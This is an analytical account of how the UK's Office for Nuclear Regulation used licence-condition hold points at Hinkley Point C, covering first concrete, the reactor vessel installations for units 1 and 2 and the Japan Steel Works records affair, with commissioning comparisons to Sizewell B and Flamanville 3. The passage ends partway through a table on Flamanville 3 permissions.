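Every consultee must endorse the decision. If one disagrees, ONR must resolve the disagreement and record how it did so, and the director may call a panel at which the specialists explain their work. If the consultees still do not endorse the decision, the senior inspector rejects the report and asks ONR's staff or the licensee for more work.

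The consultees are independent of one another, but they all rely on the same finished report, which already recommends a decision. They give only a view on that decision and do not repeat the full review. They could catch a weak argument or an unreasonable conclusion, but they would be much less likely to notice a hazard that the specialists had left out of their sample.

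## 2012 to 2022: the first hold points at Hinkley Point C

### The licence, and a rehearsal in 2014

Hinkley Point C shows how ONR turns its powers into a project schedule. ONR licensed the site in late 2012, after an 18-month assessment that produced more than 40 specialist reports. The licensee, NNB Generation Company (HPC) Limited (NNB GenCo), is a subsidiary of the French utility EDF. It planned to build two reactors of the EPR design.

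ONR's *Commencement of First Nuclear Safety Concrete at Hinkley Point C* (2017) dates the licence to December 2012, but two later ONR reports, *Commencement of Construction of Unit 1 Pumping Station at Hinkley Point C* (2018) and *Construction of Hinkley Point C* (2018), date it to November. Perhaps ONR granted the licence in one month and it took effect in the next, but none of the three reports explains the difference.

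For the next few years NNB GenCo moved earth, removed old asbestos and laid temporary roads. In 2013 ONR expected more than three years to pass between the licence and the first structural concrete, with no formal occasion in that time to report on the company's performance. ONR therefore agreed with the company to hold a rehearsal.

ONR called this the first "convergence point", its term for a milestone at which inspectors record a collective judgement of the licensee's readiness. Later convergence points would coincide with hold points, but this one would not "permission or constrain any activities", according to ONR's *First Project Convergence Point at Hinkley Point C* (2014). The company practised its internal procedure for releasing a hold point, and ONR practised assessing the result.

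The inspectors found that the company had submitted little new safety case material since 2012 because it was waiting for a decision to fund construction. ONR had therefore seen only some of the design work. Several design questions were open, including the ventilation of the buildings that house safety systems, the load on the last-resort diesel generators, and whether to store used fuel wet or dry. ONR also wanted the company to consider how a disintegrating turbine would affect the site layout, which the first concrete would begin to fix.

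The inspector who summed up the design work was most worried about questions left over from GDA. The regulators had accepted the EPR design with 716 "assessment findings", which a future licensee would have to resolve by set points in construction. The inspector considered slow progress on them one of the biggest regulatory risks to the project. NNB GenCo thus had a list of ONR's concerns more than two years before the first real decision, although nothing would stop if it performed badly at the rehearsal.

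### Five cornerstones, and the stages ONR chose

NNB GenCo divided the project into stages under LC 19 and proposed the hold points between them. It put the hold points where badly planned or executed work would start to carry a much greater risk to nuclear safety. Its own board had to approve the release of the most important ones.

In October 2016, a month after the government gave the project its final go-ahead, ONR specified two hold points under LC 19(4): the first nuclear safety concrete anywhere on the site and the first concrete for the foundation of the unit 1 reactor. ONR expected a long gap between the two, so in December it used a derived power to add another for the unit 1 pumping station.

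ONR organised its assessments around five themes that it calls cornerstones:

- the design and safety case
- the organisation's capability
- compliance with the licence conditions
- ordinary health and safety, including fire
- nuclear security and safeguards, which are the checks that nobody diverts nuclear material

Specialists first report on their own subjects. The lead inspector for each cornerstone then combines their findings and recommends whether ONR should give permission. The project inspector brings the cornerstone reports together in the project assessment report. For the first concrete, the organisational cornerstone alone covered 17 areas of work.

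This structure assesses the company's management separately from the engineering, which is sensible because a good design only helps if people on the site follow it. But each layer summarises the one below, so a specialist's doubt may be only a sentence long by the time it reaches the senior inspector who signs.

| Work held | Power | Formal request | Release | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear safety concrete (hold point 1.2.1) | Consent, LC 19(4) | 16 December 2016 | 7 March 2017 | 81 days |
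| Unit 1 pumping station (2.2.1) | Agreement, under LC 19(1) arrangements | 30 May 2018 | 26 July 2018 | 57 days |
| Unit 1 nuclear island concrete (1.2.2) | Consent, LC 19(4) | November 2018 | November 2018 | Less than a week until ONR accepted the assessment report |
| Bulk mechanical, electrical and ventilation installation | Not established | Not established | End of November 2021 | Not established |
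| Arrival of the first reactor cooling component (2.2.10) | Agreement, under LC 19(1) arrangements | 27 April 2022 | Assessment report dated 20 June 2022 | 54 days until the report |

All the known intervals are shorter than the three months that ONR advises licensees to allow.

### First concrete: three objections, then consent

The first hold covered the "technical galleries", mostly underground concrete structures that carry cooling water, gases and electricity to the reactors and other buildings. They are fairly simple to build, but ONR cared about them because they limit where other buildings can go, and because a gallery that is too small is hard to enlarge later. Its inspectors checked whether the cooling pipes had enough spare capacity for higher flows, and whether the galleries had room for cables and maintenance.

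The full safety report for construction was not due until July 2017. The company relied instead on its 2012 version and a supplement that justified the galleries alone. It had to show that it could separate the galleries from the parts of the design that were still changing.

Specialists in external hazards, civil engineering, and radioactive waste and decommissioning concluded that the first version of this case did not support consent. ONR recorded their objections as level 3 regulatory issues, on a scale where level 1 is the most important. Closing a level 3 issue requires the agreement of an internal ONR board. NNB GenCo supplied more justification, which the same specialists then accepted.

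ONR had also assigned 42 of the 716 GDA findings to this milestone. It accepted that the company had either closed each one or made adequate progress on it. Some of ONR's checks had little to do with concrete, such as confirming that the company had a long lease on the land and an approved plan to pay for decommissioning.

NNB GenCo's own procedure required 92 actions before release. The company's nuclear safety committee, an internal panel and the board all considered the case before the company applied to ONR. At a meeting on 20 February 2017, ONR commended the company for how it had closed the last actions, and gave consent 15 days later.

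Early in the work, both ONR and NNB GenCo investigated deficiencies in how workers had laid "substitution concrete" at the site of the first pour. ONR raised three new level 3 issues, which concerned leadership and quality management under LC 17, the failure of the company and its main contractors to carry out their duties under LC 19, and the control of changes made on site under LC 20. In its report for the consent, ONR had judged the company's arrangements under all three conditions good enough.

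NNB GenCo drew up an improvement plan with 34 actions, which ONR was monitoring by mid-2017. ONR also concluded that the company's hold point process was limited as a check on whether the whole organisation was ready. NNB GenCo responded by creating a separate assessment of its own capability, which it tried out at the next hold point. The hold at first concrete had led to improvements in the design case, but it had not shown how the organisation would perform once pouring began.

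### The pumping station: a chance to check the repairs

The pumping station supplies filtered sea water to cool the plant. The company needed ONR's agreement before it could pour the foundation raft for unit 1. The inspectors concentrated on civil engineering, external hazards, mechanical engineering and fault studies, which examine what happens when equipment fails. They again wanted to know whether the building could accommodate larger pipes, pumps or heat exchangers if later design work required them.

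ONR's influence began more than a year before the company's formal request in May 2018. In March 2017 the company shared a draft list of what it would have to complete before releasing the hold. ONR found the draft inadequate, and the company revised both the list and its wider procedure. ONR said it was satisfied in December 2017.

Before giving permission for the pumping station, ONR also followed up the faulty concrete work by requiring NNB GenCo to complete the relevant top-priority actions in the improvement plan. The company did so, and made completion one of its own conditions for release.

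In 2016 falsified records came to light at Creusot Forge, a French factory and key supplier to the project. In response, ONR's chief nuclear inspector ordered an inspection in autumn 2017 of how NNB GenCo managed its suppliers. The inspection found shortfalls under LC 17. The inspector responsible for licence compliance still thought it would be "disproportionate" to withhold agreement, because the pumping station was a relatively limited job and the company was generally controlling work at the site.

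After the civil engineering assessment was complete, ONR learned of a problem in the modelling of friction between the building and the surrounding soil and backfill. The company tested how much this mattered and reported that the raft still had enough margin. ONR's inspector stood by the original judgement but planned to continue monitoring the design of the upper structure.

### The reactor's foundation: consent with questions open

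The second consent was for the "common raft", a cross-shaped slab of about 6,800 square metres that supports the unit 1 reactor building, the fuel building and four buildings for electrical and safety systems. It is typically four metres thick under the reactor. Once poured, the raft would fix how the buildings respond to an earthquake and how much space they have.

ONR examined far more than it had for the pumping station. Its specialists covered 16 technical areas, from reactor chemistry to human factors, and all supported consent. Inspectors also visited suppliers in Japan and Portugal to see how well NNB GenCo controlled them.

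The main safety report did not contain enough evidence to justify the raft, so NNB GenCo wrote a further report for the nuclear island, the group of buildings around the reactor. ONR found that future safety cases needed substantial improvement, and in March 2018 it separately inspected how the company produced them.

Even then, the design was unfinished, and the company would confirm some of the assumptions behind it only after construction. ONR acknowledged a risk that the raft would rule out safer options, but judged it acceptably small. It carried several matters past the hold point as regulatory issues. A few of the 118 GDA findings due at this milestone also stayed open, because the inspectors were content with progress.

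The formal stage was short. ONR's project inspector produced a first draft of the assessment report on 10 October 2018, before NNB GenCo applied. The company's board approved the release on 2 November, and a senior inspector accepted ONR's report on 7 November. The first draft for the pumping station also predated the request, by a week.

### Fitting out the plant, and a hold on the wrong component

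The next large step was the bulk installation of pipes, cables and ventilation equipment. Nuclear Engineering International reported in early 2022 that ONR had agreed to it in late November 2021. The magazine calls it a hold point but does not say which legal power ONR used. It may have been a derived power, as at the pumping station, but this is only a guess based on the word "agreed".

This hold mostly concerned the workforce, which was to rise to 4,000. Many of the workers would be new to the nuclear industry, and they would work under an alliance of four contractors with a new organisational structure. ONR called the task "mammoth" and noted that the same phase had caused problems at Flamanville, the EPR project in France. It found shortfalls in how NNB GenCo monitored health and safety and fire audits, and the alliance's arrangements were not yet fully developed for the larger job.

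ONR was also concerned that some equipment from the factories might not be fit for purpose. It let the work start because the first six months would mainly involve pipe supports, cable trays and ducting, which left time to resolve this concern. It expected closer management of the first bulk work in the meantime.

A smaller permission in June 2022 shows how the definition of a hold can go wrong. In early 2018 ONR decided to hold the arrival of the first major component of the system that makes steam from the reactor's heat, because it was concerned about quality at two French factories run by the supplier Framatome. Everyone expected that component to be the unit 1 reactor vessel, from one of those factories. The order of deliveries then changed, and the first item due was a pump casing, a simple one-piece casting from an Italian factory that ONR had no such concerns about.

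The hold applied to whichever component came first, which was now the casing. ONR's *Hinkley Point C Construction* (2022) acknowledged that the hold's purpose, to check NNB GenCo's oversight of a complex welded component from Framatome, "will not be fully met". ONR still assessed the casing's structural integrity and NNB GenCo's quality management. The structural inspector could not examine Framatome's fracture calculations because Framatome had not yet formally issued them. The inspector accepted this for delivery, on the understanding that NNB GenCo would approve the calculations before installing the casing.

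ONR closed the gap by planning lighter holds on the release of selected later components from their factories, including both reactor vessels and the first steam generator. NNB GenCo had to change its LC 19 arrangements to allow these holds, because this form of permission was new to the project. If ONR had named the reactor vessel in the original hold, the change in delivery order would not have mattered.

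### Why did ONR never refuse?

None of these accounts records a refusal, a delay that ONR imposed after a formal request, or formal conditions attached to a permission. ONR did set terms in practice, such as the actions it wanted finished before the pumping station could start. It also made many smaller decisions at Hinkley Point C, which may include a refusal.

One explanation is that ONR and the company settle their disagreements before the company applies for consent. ONR had already raised objections when NNB GenCo applied to pour the first concrete, because the application listed the company's reply to them among its supporting documents. The company chooses when to apply and has little reason to do so while it expects a refusal. If it postpones an application because inspectors are unhappy, the record shows no refusal, even though ONR has in effect stopped the work.

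The less flattering explanation is that the hold is a formality. ONR repeatedly let work start with questions still open because it judged progress adequate for that stage. It had nearly finished its report on the reactor's foundation when the request arrived, so refusing that week would have meant reversing a draft recommendation. The faulty concrete work of 2017 also shows that ONR could examine a company at length and still misjudge how it would perform.

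The first explanation is better supported for the design. Three groups of specialists initially opposed pouring the first concrete, and the company had to produce more evidence to change their minds. It also had to rewrite its hold point procedure after ONR criticised it, which suggests that permission was not automatic. The evidence is weaker for the organisation's readiness, because what can be examined before a pour is mostly procedures, interviews and plans.

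The accounts cannot show whether ONR would have refused if the company had been ready to pour and the inspectors had not been satisfied. The pumping station was not such a case, because ONR expected the last outstanding document to be ready well before the company needed to start. A better measure of the holds' effect would be how often NNB GenCo changed its design or postponed an application because of ONR's objections. The project assessment reports record some of the changes but do not count the postponements, so it is also hard to say how much these holds added to the project's cost and delay.

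## 2022 to 2026: two identical reactor vessels, two forms of permission

The 2022 pump casing had taken the place of the unit 1 reactor pressure vessel, the component ONR most wanted to hold. ONR dealt with the vessel separately, and its published records trace that hold point from a factory in France to the lift at Hinkley Point C. The station needs two vessels of the same design. ONR consented to the first vessel's installation two years after its release from the factory. For the second, ONR carried out one readiness inspection in the month of the lift and otherwise relied heavily on the licensee's own procedure.

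### A component that must not fail

The vessel holds the reactor core and the water that cools it. It is about 13 metres long, weighs almost 500 tonnes and has a stainless steel lining to resist corrosion. Eight nozzles connect it to the pipes of the primary circuit, which carries heat away from the core.

Nobody can show that the consequences of a reactor vessel failure would be tolerable, so NNB GenCo cannot assume a failure and show that the plant would cope, as it can for many other components. According to ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), the assessment report for unit 1, the vessel is therefore a "high integrity component", and the safety case has to show that a major failure is too unlikely to need planning for. To support that claim, the materials, manufacture, inspections and stress analysis must all meet stricter requirements than those in the normal design code.

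Much of the evidence that a reactor vessel is sound is in records. Engineers cannot measure a vessel's resistance to cracking by trying to crack it, so they test samples of the same steel and rely on documents that link each sample to its forging. If those documents are wrong, the evidence for the vessel is weaker even if the steel is good.

### Leaving the factory with 20 points open

Framatome assembled the vessel at its St Marcel factory. When ONR planned its lighter hold on the vessel's release in June 2022, it had open issues about the steel's fracture toughness, the monitoring of radiation damage and the welding of the control rod mechanisms. It also noted that the vessel was under significant schedule pressure.

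In October 2022 an inspector checked a sample of the manufacturing records, after an earlier inspection had found shortfalls in how the factory kept them. The sample was complete and the factory was making satisfactory progress, according to ONR's inspection record, *Hinkley Point C* (2023). But the inspector thought users would need a guide to work out which parts belonged to which assembly. It was also unclear how NNB GenCo would keep its access to Framatome's internal inspection records.

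A more serious problem with records had emerged in May 2022, when Japan Steel Works (JSW), which forges large steel parts for reactors around the world, reported that it had found altered test results at its Muroran plant. *Irregularities in equipment manufacturing at Japan Steel Works* (2023), a notice from the French nuclear regulator ASN, explains that the changes affected chemical analyses and measurements of hardness and residual stress. They mainly concerned turbines for thermal power stations. JSW initially said its nuclear work was unaffected because a separate quality department oversaw it.

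A special committee that included outside lawyers found otherwise. On 14 November 2022 it reported irregularities in 20 components for nuclear equipment, the oldest from 2013. Six involved orders for EDF. ASN identified only one of these six, part of a steam generator at Cruas in France, and EDF concluded that the affected equipment was still sound.

ONR allowed the unit 1 vessel to leave St Marcel that month. It had assessed the vessel's structural integrity and, separately, what NNB GenCo was doing about JSW. NNB GenCo listed 20 "open points" to settle later. Letting the vessel leave before they were settled was probably a reasonable risk, since a vessel in a warehouse can still go back to the factory. The vessel reached Hinkley Point C in February 2023 and went into storage, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*.

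### Why a crane lift needed full consent

In March 2023 an ONR board endorsed using a primary power for the installation. ONR issued the specification under LC 19(4) in July, and this time it named the vessel itself. The hold applied from when the vessel left its store on the site.

The lift carried little direct nuclear risk because the vessel contained no fuel. It could injure workers, and a collision or a drop could damage the vessel or the equipment around it. ONR acknowledged that these risks alone would probably not have led it to use a licence instrument.

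Its main reasons came from the factory release. Some work needed for the high-integrity claims was unfinished, and ONR wanted to be confident that the remaining risk was low. It also had to establish whether Framatome's earlier quality problems or the irregular JSW records had undermined the safety case.

ONR also wanted to explain publicly why it trusted the vessel, and called the chance to publish a project assessment report "an important factor" in its choice. Mahtab Khan, ONR's head of regulation at Hinkley Point C, later mentioned too that the task was complex and that nobody had installed a reactor vessel in the UK for more than 30 years.

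ONR's general argument for early holds applied here too, although ONR did not mention it. A defective vessel would be far more expensive to replace once workers had welded it into the primary circuit.

### Doubts about the Japanese forgings

In May 2023, between the board's decision and the specification, ONR inspected how Framatome and NNB GenCo were responding to the JSW affair. The inspection record is also titled *Hinkley Point C* (2023), because ONR uses that title for all its inspections at the site.

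The central question was whether the test samples came from the forgings JSW said they did. NNB GenCo could show why it trusted the labels on the archived samples. Independent observers had not watched JSW mark and remove the samples for every forging, but the inspectors saw evidence that the risk of misrepresentation was low. NNB GenCo had also arranged independent repeats of the ultrasonic inspections, which look for flaws inside the metal, and concluded that these needed no further work.

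The mechanical tests were harder to settle. NNB GenCo thought its investigations had largely confirmed JSW's results, but it recognised a remaining risk because the testing laboratory might not have been independent enough. It proposed a relatively small number of new tests at an accredited French laboratory.

ONR could not yet say whether these would be enough. It wanted a systematic review of the evidence for each forging and an overall plan for the work. It rated the inspection amber and raised a regulatory issue.

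By September 2024 ONR's structural integrity specialists had considered the progress of the independent tests and recommended permission. ONR had closed eight of the nine structural issues it had raised about the vessel since 2018, presumably including the one about JSW. But its published report gives no test results and does not explain what satisfied the inspectors. This is disappointing because ONR had chosen a full consent partly to make public why it was confident.

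### Inside the company: 26 actions and three reviews

NNB GenCo began preparing for the hold point before ONR issued the specification. The company's procedure requires a management expectations document, which lists what must be complete before a hold point can be released. The hold point panel, a standing group within the company, considered a draft for the vessel in April 2023. The Nuclear Safety Committee gave its advice in June, and the panel's chair reported that the panel had endorsed a revised version in early October.

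That document had 11 themes, divided into 26 actions. ONR was interested in six of the themes:

- the organisation
- the safety case
- security
- the design of the lifting equipment
- construction
- emergency arrangements

NNB GenCo also wrote down the risks each theme was meant to address. For the safety case theme, one risk was that installation might start without enough evidence that the JSW findings did not affect the vessel.

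The company compiled a pack of evidence for each action, and the panel reviewed the packs on 11 July and 29 August 2024. Unfinished actions went into a residual action plan, and the panel agreed that the hold point could be released once they were complete. The vessel could not leave its store until the panel's chair, the head of internal regulation and the manager of the hold point had all signed to confirm this.

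The company's internal regulator separately reviewed the project's readiness. It was content for the project to continue, provided three further actions were complete before the vessel moved, and these went into the same plan.

On 25 September the Nuclear Safety Committee spent 90 minutes on the hold point. It had the panel's evidence and the internal regulator's findings, and all the members supported release.

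ONR's observers at the August panel and the September committee reported that the panel had challenged the evidence effectively and that the committee had asked a diverse range of questions. This is good evidence that the reviews were more than a formality. But the company ran all of them, and project staff had prepared the evidence, so ONR still needed its own specialists to judge the vessel and the site.

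### Ready to lift?

ONR's site inspector had examined whether the building and the workforce were ready. The main civil engineering problem was the ring on which the vessel would sit. It had not fitted as planned, so workers had cut some of the reinforcing steel to make room for it, and engineers had changed the specification of the surrounding concrete. ONR followed this up for months before accepting that NNB GenCo had dealt with it adequately.

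The company had also installed turnstiles at the reactor building, limited the number of people inside to 220 and banned battery charging there to reduce the risk of fire. In July 2024 ONR inspected the commissioning of the polar crane, the large crane inside the building, and found that it met good practice.

ONR had an open regulatory issue about how NNB GenCo monitored lifting operations, but the company had made significant progress on it and planned extra oversight for this lift. ONR's count of its recent inspections is unreliable, since it gives a total of 57 but lists 49 green ratings and 10 amber ones, which add up to 59. The site inspector judged that the amber ratings were either irrelevant to the installation or based on shortfalls where progress was adequate.

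Teams had already used the installation method at the EPR projects in China, France and Finland, and NNB GenCo had drawn on their experience.

### Consent with matters still open

NNB GenCo formally asked for consent in October 2024, with 12 residual actions open. It planned to complete them during the four weeks before the target date for moving the vessel, telling ONR as it closed each one. ONR planned to issue the consent about a week before the target date, so it could delay the consent if the work fell behind.

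Some other matters were to stay open even after the vessel was in place.

| Matter | Position during ONR's assessment | When it had to close |
|---|---|---|
| Residual actions | 12 open at the time of the request | Before the vessel left its store |
| Open points from the factory release | 6 of 20 still open | Before hot functional testing |
| Design findings from GDA | 15 of 64 deferred, the rest closed | At later milestones |
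| ONR's structural issues raised since 2018 | 1 of 9 still open | After installation, with no date given |

ONR accepted the six open points because the remaining work would not affect the decision to install the vessel. The work would generally further confirm that the vessel was sound. NNB GenCo had to finish it before hot functional testing, which tries out the plant at high temperature before fuel is loaded. Until then, a flaw in the vessel could not release radiation from a reactor core because the vessel would contain no fuel.

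ONR deferred the 15 design findings because some of the work they required turned out to come after the reactor pressure vessel (RPV) was installed. During GDA, the regulators had set "install RPV" as the deadline for many findings about the vessel's quality. In 2022 ONR had similarly moved three findings about forgings from the pump casing's hold point to this one. Nearly a quarter of the deadlines for the vessel had therefore been wrong, which is not surprising when regulators set them years before anyone has a detailed construction schedule.

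The one structural issue still open concerned the "safe ends", short pieces that Framatome had welded to the nozzles so that workers on site would not have to join two different metals. NNB GenCo still had to provide better evidence of their tensile properties, roughly how they behave when pulled. ONR's specialists also found a minor shortfall in how the company had assessed the combined risks to the same parts. ONR judged that neither issue had to be resolved before installation.

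This was perhaps the least comfortable open matter, because the pipes would be welded to the safe ends soon after installation. If later evidence was unfavourable, the repair would be harder and NNB GenCo could argue that its cost was disproportionate. ONR relied on its judgement that unfavourable evidence was unlikely, and on its power to stop the project later.

ONR's regular report on the site dates the consent to November 2024 (ONR, 2025). The formal stage, from request to consent, therefore took less than two months, but the consent came 16 months after the specification. In ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C*, Khan described "months of activity" by the regulator's technical experts.

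To install the vessel, workers drove it to the fuel building on a transporter and raised it with a temporary gantry crane to a floor 19.5 metres up. They slid it on rails into the reactor building, turned it upright and lowered it into the reactor pit, with 40 millimetres to spare on either side. They finished on 3 December, according to Creamer Media (2024).

The vessel had by then been in storage for about 22 months. ONR should not be blamed for all of that time, because the reactor building probably could not have taken the vessel much sooner. The building had received its dome less than a year earlier, and its polar crane was still being commissioned in July 2024.

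### Unit 2: less paper, and three accidents in between

In 2022, ONR planned to require its permission for the second vessel's release from the factory as well, to check that Framatome and NNB GenCo had learned from the first. By October 2025 it had dropped this requirement and kept only an inspection.

According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026), there was so much evidence for each part of the vessel that the inspector sampled only one of the eight nozzles. The inspector could trace the parts and their tests through the records, and found that NNB GenCo had improved its release process since unit 1. Such a small sample is more useful for checking whether the licensee's process works, which was the stated purpose, than for finding a defect in a particular vessel.

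The next inspection, in November 2025, was less reassuring. ONR looked into three incidents in which installation work had damaged the primary circuit. They involved a pump casing and two steam generators, the large heat exchangers next to the reactor. At least the steam generator incidents must have happened after the first vessel was installed, because the steam generators were not yet in place in December 2024. Framatome was the installation contractor in both cases.

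The damage had been repaired, and ONR considered NNB GenCo's first two investigations adequate, but the third was still under way. ONR was by then preparing for the installation of another large component, the unit 1 pressuriser. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026), the inspector called the documents for that lift "overly complex". They were spread across several files and relied too much on the briefing workers would receive just before the job. The inspector still rated the arrangements green because they generally met good practice and NNB GenCo had promised closer supervision, but advised ONR to consider checking at a later installation whether the lift plans had become simpler.

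The second vessel arrived in January 2026 (EDF Energy, *Hinkley Point C takes another step forward*, 2026). In May, ONR carried out the readiness inspection for its installation. The inspectors examined the lifting arrangements, the vessel's condition in storage and the state of the reactor building. They found no shortfalls and saw improvements in several areas. One inspector gave advice on four sensitive tasks in the lift plan, and NNB GenCo made changes before the inspection ended.

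*Hinkley Point C* (2026), ONR's record of that inspection, explains that ONR did not require NNB GenCo to finish its planned preparations before getting permission, because ONR had enough confidence in the company's hold point process. That process would include the internal regulator. But for unit 1, ONR had arranged to hear about each remaining action before it signed.

ONR gave permission through its flexible approach, and the lift began on Thursday 28 May. The vessel was in position by the next afternoon, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures*.

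| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control at the factory | Lighter permission, November 2022 | Inspection only, October 2025 |
| Arrival on site | February 2023 | January 2026 |
| Formal request to install | October 2024 | No published date |
| Permission to install | Consent under LC 19(4), November 2024 | Flexible permission, May 2026 |
| Installation complete | 3 December 2024 | 29 May 2026 |
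| Time from arrival to installation | About 22 months | Between four and five months |

The public record is also much less detailed for unit 2. For unit 1, ONR published a full assessment report that set out the open matters and its reasons for accepting them. For unit 2, it published brief inspection records and a news item, which contain little detail about the steel or any questions still open. A lighter permission can save inspectors' time partly by reducing what they have to write, but outsiders then have less information to check.

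### How much was repeat work?

The comparison suggests that ONR did not have to reassess from scratch much of what it had examined for the first vessel, such as whether NNB GenCo's hold point procedure worked and whether the site could control a heavy lift. For the second vessel, it could check that its earlier conclusions still held. Khan attributed the quicker decision to confidence in the licensee's arrangements gained from unit 1.

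For unit 2, however, NNB GenCo replaced the temporary gantry with Big Carl, the world's largest crane, to lift the vessel outside the building. EDF Energy's *Big Carl lifts Hinkley Point C's second nuclear reactor into place* (2026) says that this saved space, time and money. ONR thus used the lighter permission for the lift that departed from earlier EPR practice, though the lift had never been its main reason for requiring consent and the site had plenty of experience with heavy loads. The change of crane did mean that some of the evidence from unit 1 no longer applied.

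The published dates don't show how much time the lighter permission saved. ONR says only that the process took a "much shorter" time. Comparing 16 months for unit 1 with a few weeks for unit 2 would be unfair, because the 16 months include the time NNB GenCo needed to prepare its evidence, while the few weeks leave out the inspections of late 2025. The shorter wait in storage isn't a good measure either, because it may partly reflect faster construction. EDF Energy says that unit 2 is going up 20 to 30% faster than unit 1, and credits innovation and experienced teams repeating the same design. A fair comparison would need the hours that ONR and NNB GenCo spent on each permission, and any days when workers were ready to lift but had to wait.

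The two cases also provide little evidence about safety. A successful lift shows that the crane, the rails and the crew worked, but it does not test whether the steel will last for decades under radiation. Vessels built to the same design can also differ in quality, because each has its own forgings, welds and test records. The JSW affair was about this kind of difference. Only a case with a defective vessel would show whether the lighter route is as good at catching defects.

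ONR also chose the lighter route for unit 2 because it was already confident, so the good result there does not show that unit 1 could safely have gone the same way. The damaged steam generators show the risk of assuming too much from one good installation. They were different components, but the same contractor had installed the first vessel under arrangements that ONR had found adequate.

ONR now plans to apply what it has learned to Sizewell C, which will use the same reactor design, so the engineering lessons should carry over well. But ONR's confidence at unit 2 came partly from NNB GenCo's experience of taking one vessel through the process, and Sizewell C has a different licensee.

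## Commissioning stage by stage: Sizewell B, Flamanville 3 and Hinkley Point C

The early holds at Hinkley Point C covered concrete, pipework and steel, none of which contained nuclear material. The nuclear hazard begins during commissioning, but the regulator also has better evidence by then. When deciding whether a reactor may go above 25% of full power, it can look at measurements from the same reactor at 25%, whereas for a foundation slab it has to rely on drawings, calculations and inspections.

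### What LC 21 requires

LC 21 uses the same system of stages and consents as the construction conditions, but most of it concerns testing.

Under LC 21(5), the licensee must appoint suitably qualified people to control, witness, record and assess the tests. Because the licensee chooses them, inspectors check whether they are independent enough to challenge the work, according to *LC21*, ONR's commissioning inspection guide, reissued in April 2026. LC 21(6) requires full and accurate records of every test, so a licensee that repeats a failed test must keep the record of the failure too.

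LC 21(7) binds the licensee even if ONR has specified nothing. The licensee may run the plant for tests, but it may not begin ordinary operation until it has considered a report on the relevant stage, including the test results. It must also have considered a safety case that covers every modification since construction began and anything that commissioning has changed. Because the finished plant always differs somewhat from the original design, the licensee has to show that the plant as built is safe.

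The licensee carries out this review itself, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can add its own check. As worded in ONR's handbook, licence condition (LC) 21(4) lets ONR hold a new reactor between test stages, and LC 21(8) lets it notify the licensee that it must submit the safety case and obtain consent before normal operation.

ONR expects the licensee to resolve technical queries before moving to the next stage. It also wants the licensee to review all "concessions" (decisions to accept work that departs from the specification) together. A dozen concessions in the same cooling system might be harmful in combination even if each would be harmless alone.

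Under LC 4(5), ONR can impose a hold even earlier, by requiring consent before the licensee first brings nuclear material onto the site for a new installation. A separate hold at this point is useful because fuel may arrive long before it is used. At Flamanville 3, the EPR that EDF built in Normandy, EDF stored fuel on the site from 2020 and loaded it in 2024, according to ASN, the French regulator. Until then, EDF had to guard the fuel and store it safely beside an unfinished reactor.

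### What each stage of testing can reveal

Commissioning proceeds from single components to the whole plant. ONR's *Control and instrumentation aspects of nuclear plant commissioning* (2024) describes the philosophy as "make no assumptions", though ONR accepts that no project can fully achieve this.

In cold tests, workers fill the circuits with water and pressurise them at low temperature. This can reveal leaks, faulty valves and wrong connections that a factory test could not, because the factory had only one part of the system. ONR also warns that many factory tests focus on whether the supplier has met its contract.

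Hot functional tests bring the circuits to operating temperature and pressure without fuel, largely using heat from the main pumps. Pipes expand and may press against their supports, and machines that worked separately have to work together. The tests also run for longer, which can reveal faults such as a pump that works for a few minutes but overheats or vibrates after several hours.

Engineers also need to test how the plant behaves when things go wrong. ONR recommends simulating blown fuses as well as cutting the power to whole areas of a plant, because a partial failure can be worse than a complete one. Some equipment may keep running after losing contact with the equipment it depends on.

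Once the fuel is loaded, the operators can also test how water flows through a real core and how quickly the control rods drop into it. At Flamanville 3, EDF then had to carry out another series of cold and hot tests that required a loaded core.

First criticality then lets physicists compare the actual chain reaction with their predictions. At Flamanville 3, EDF planned to hold the reaction at 0.2% of full power, according to Enerdata's *EDF begins operations on the 1.65 GW Flamanville EPR nuclear reactor (France)* (2024). At such low power, a reactor makes few fission products and needs little cooling after it shuts down, so this is a relatively safe time to discover a mistake.

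As the power rises, the reactor produces enough heat for engineers to calibrate the instruments that control and protect it. They can also test the steam equipment and the plant's response to sudden disturbances, such as losing the connection to the grid. Each stage provides evidence for the next while the possible harm is still limited. For example, engineers have already checked at 25% power that the instruments needed to protect the reactor at 80% work.

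Commissioning is too short to show that a safety system meets a target such as one failure in 10,000 demands, so the licensee still has to rely on analysis for rare failures. Commissioning can also miss faults that appear only after months of use.

### Sizewell B, 1994 and 1995

Sizewell B in Suffolk was Britain's first commercial pressurised water reactor. Nuclear Electric, which had taken over the project from the CEGB, received the first fuel on 14 February 1994, according to Hansard (1994). It began loading on 17 September, within 73 months of the first permanent structural concrete. Hansard (1995) gives the original plan as 72 months, so the project was still close to schedule at that point despite the regulator's holds.

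The Independent's *Sizewell loads up* reported that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had given the go-ahead for fuel loading. Hansard (1995) records that the reactor was close to full temperature by 11 January 1995 and that a minister expected first criticality that month.

The company invited Lord Wakeham, a former energy secretary, to open the station. He was not an "authorised person" under nuclear law, so he was allowed only to switch on a computer display. The Independent reported that the reactor went critical that evening, after the guests had left. It first supplied the grid on 14 February 1995, according to EDF's *Sizewell B turns thirty!* (2025), exactly a year after the fuel arrived.

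The newspaper's account shows that the inspectorate controlled fuel loading, but it is unclear when the inspectorate formally consented to first criticality and the later increases in power, or what terms it set.

Inspectors were still concerned about one mistake from this period nearly 20 years later. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C Nuclear Site Licensing* (2013), workers had started using a crane that would later matter to nuclear safety before the company requested permission under the LC 21 hold point. People can easily mistake such a crane for ordinary construction equipment, and a plant enters commissioning in parts, so workers may be testing one system while they install another next to it.

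A hold on commissioning therefore works only if everyone knows when each system moves from installation to testing. In its 2026 guide, ONR asks large projects to explain in a commissioning strategy how they will control that move.

### Flamanville 3, 2024 and 2025

Flamanville 3 has the same basic design as Hinkley Point C, and its permissions are much easier to follow. *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024), issued by the regulator ASN, authorised EDF to load fuel and start testing, but required further agreement before first criticality, before exceeding 25% of full power and before exceeding 80%. ASN became ASNR in 2025, so the last two agreements came from the new body.

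| Step | EDF's request | Regulator's decision | Time taken | What EDF did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load fuel and begin start-up tests | 4 June 2021 | 7 May 2024 | 2 years 11 months | Finished loading on 15 May 2024 |
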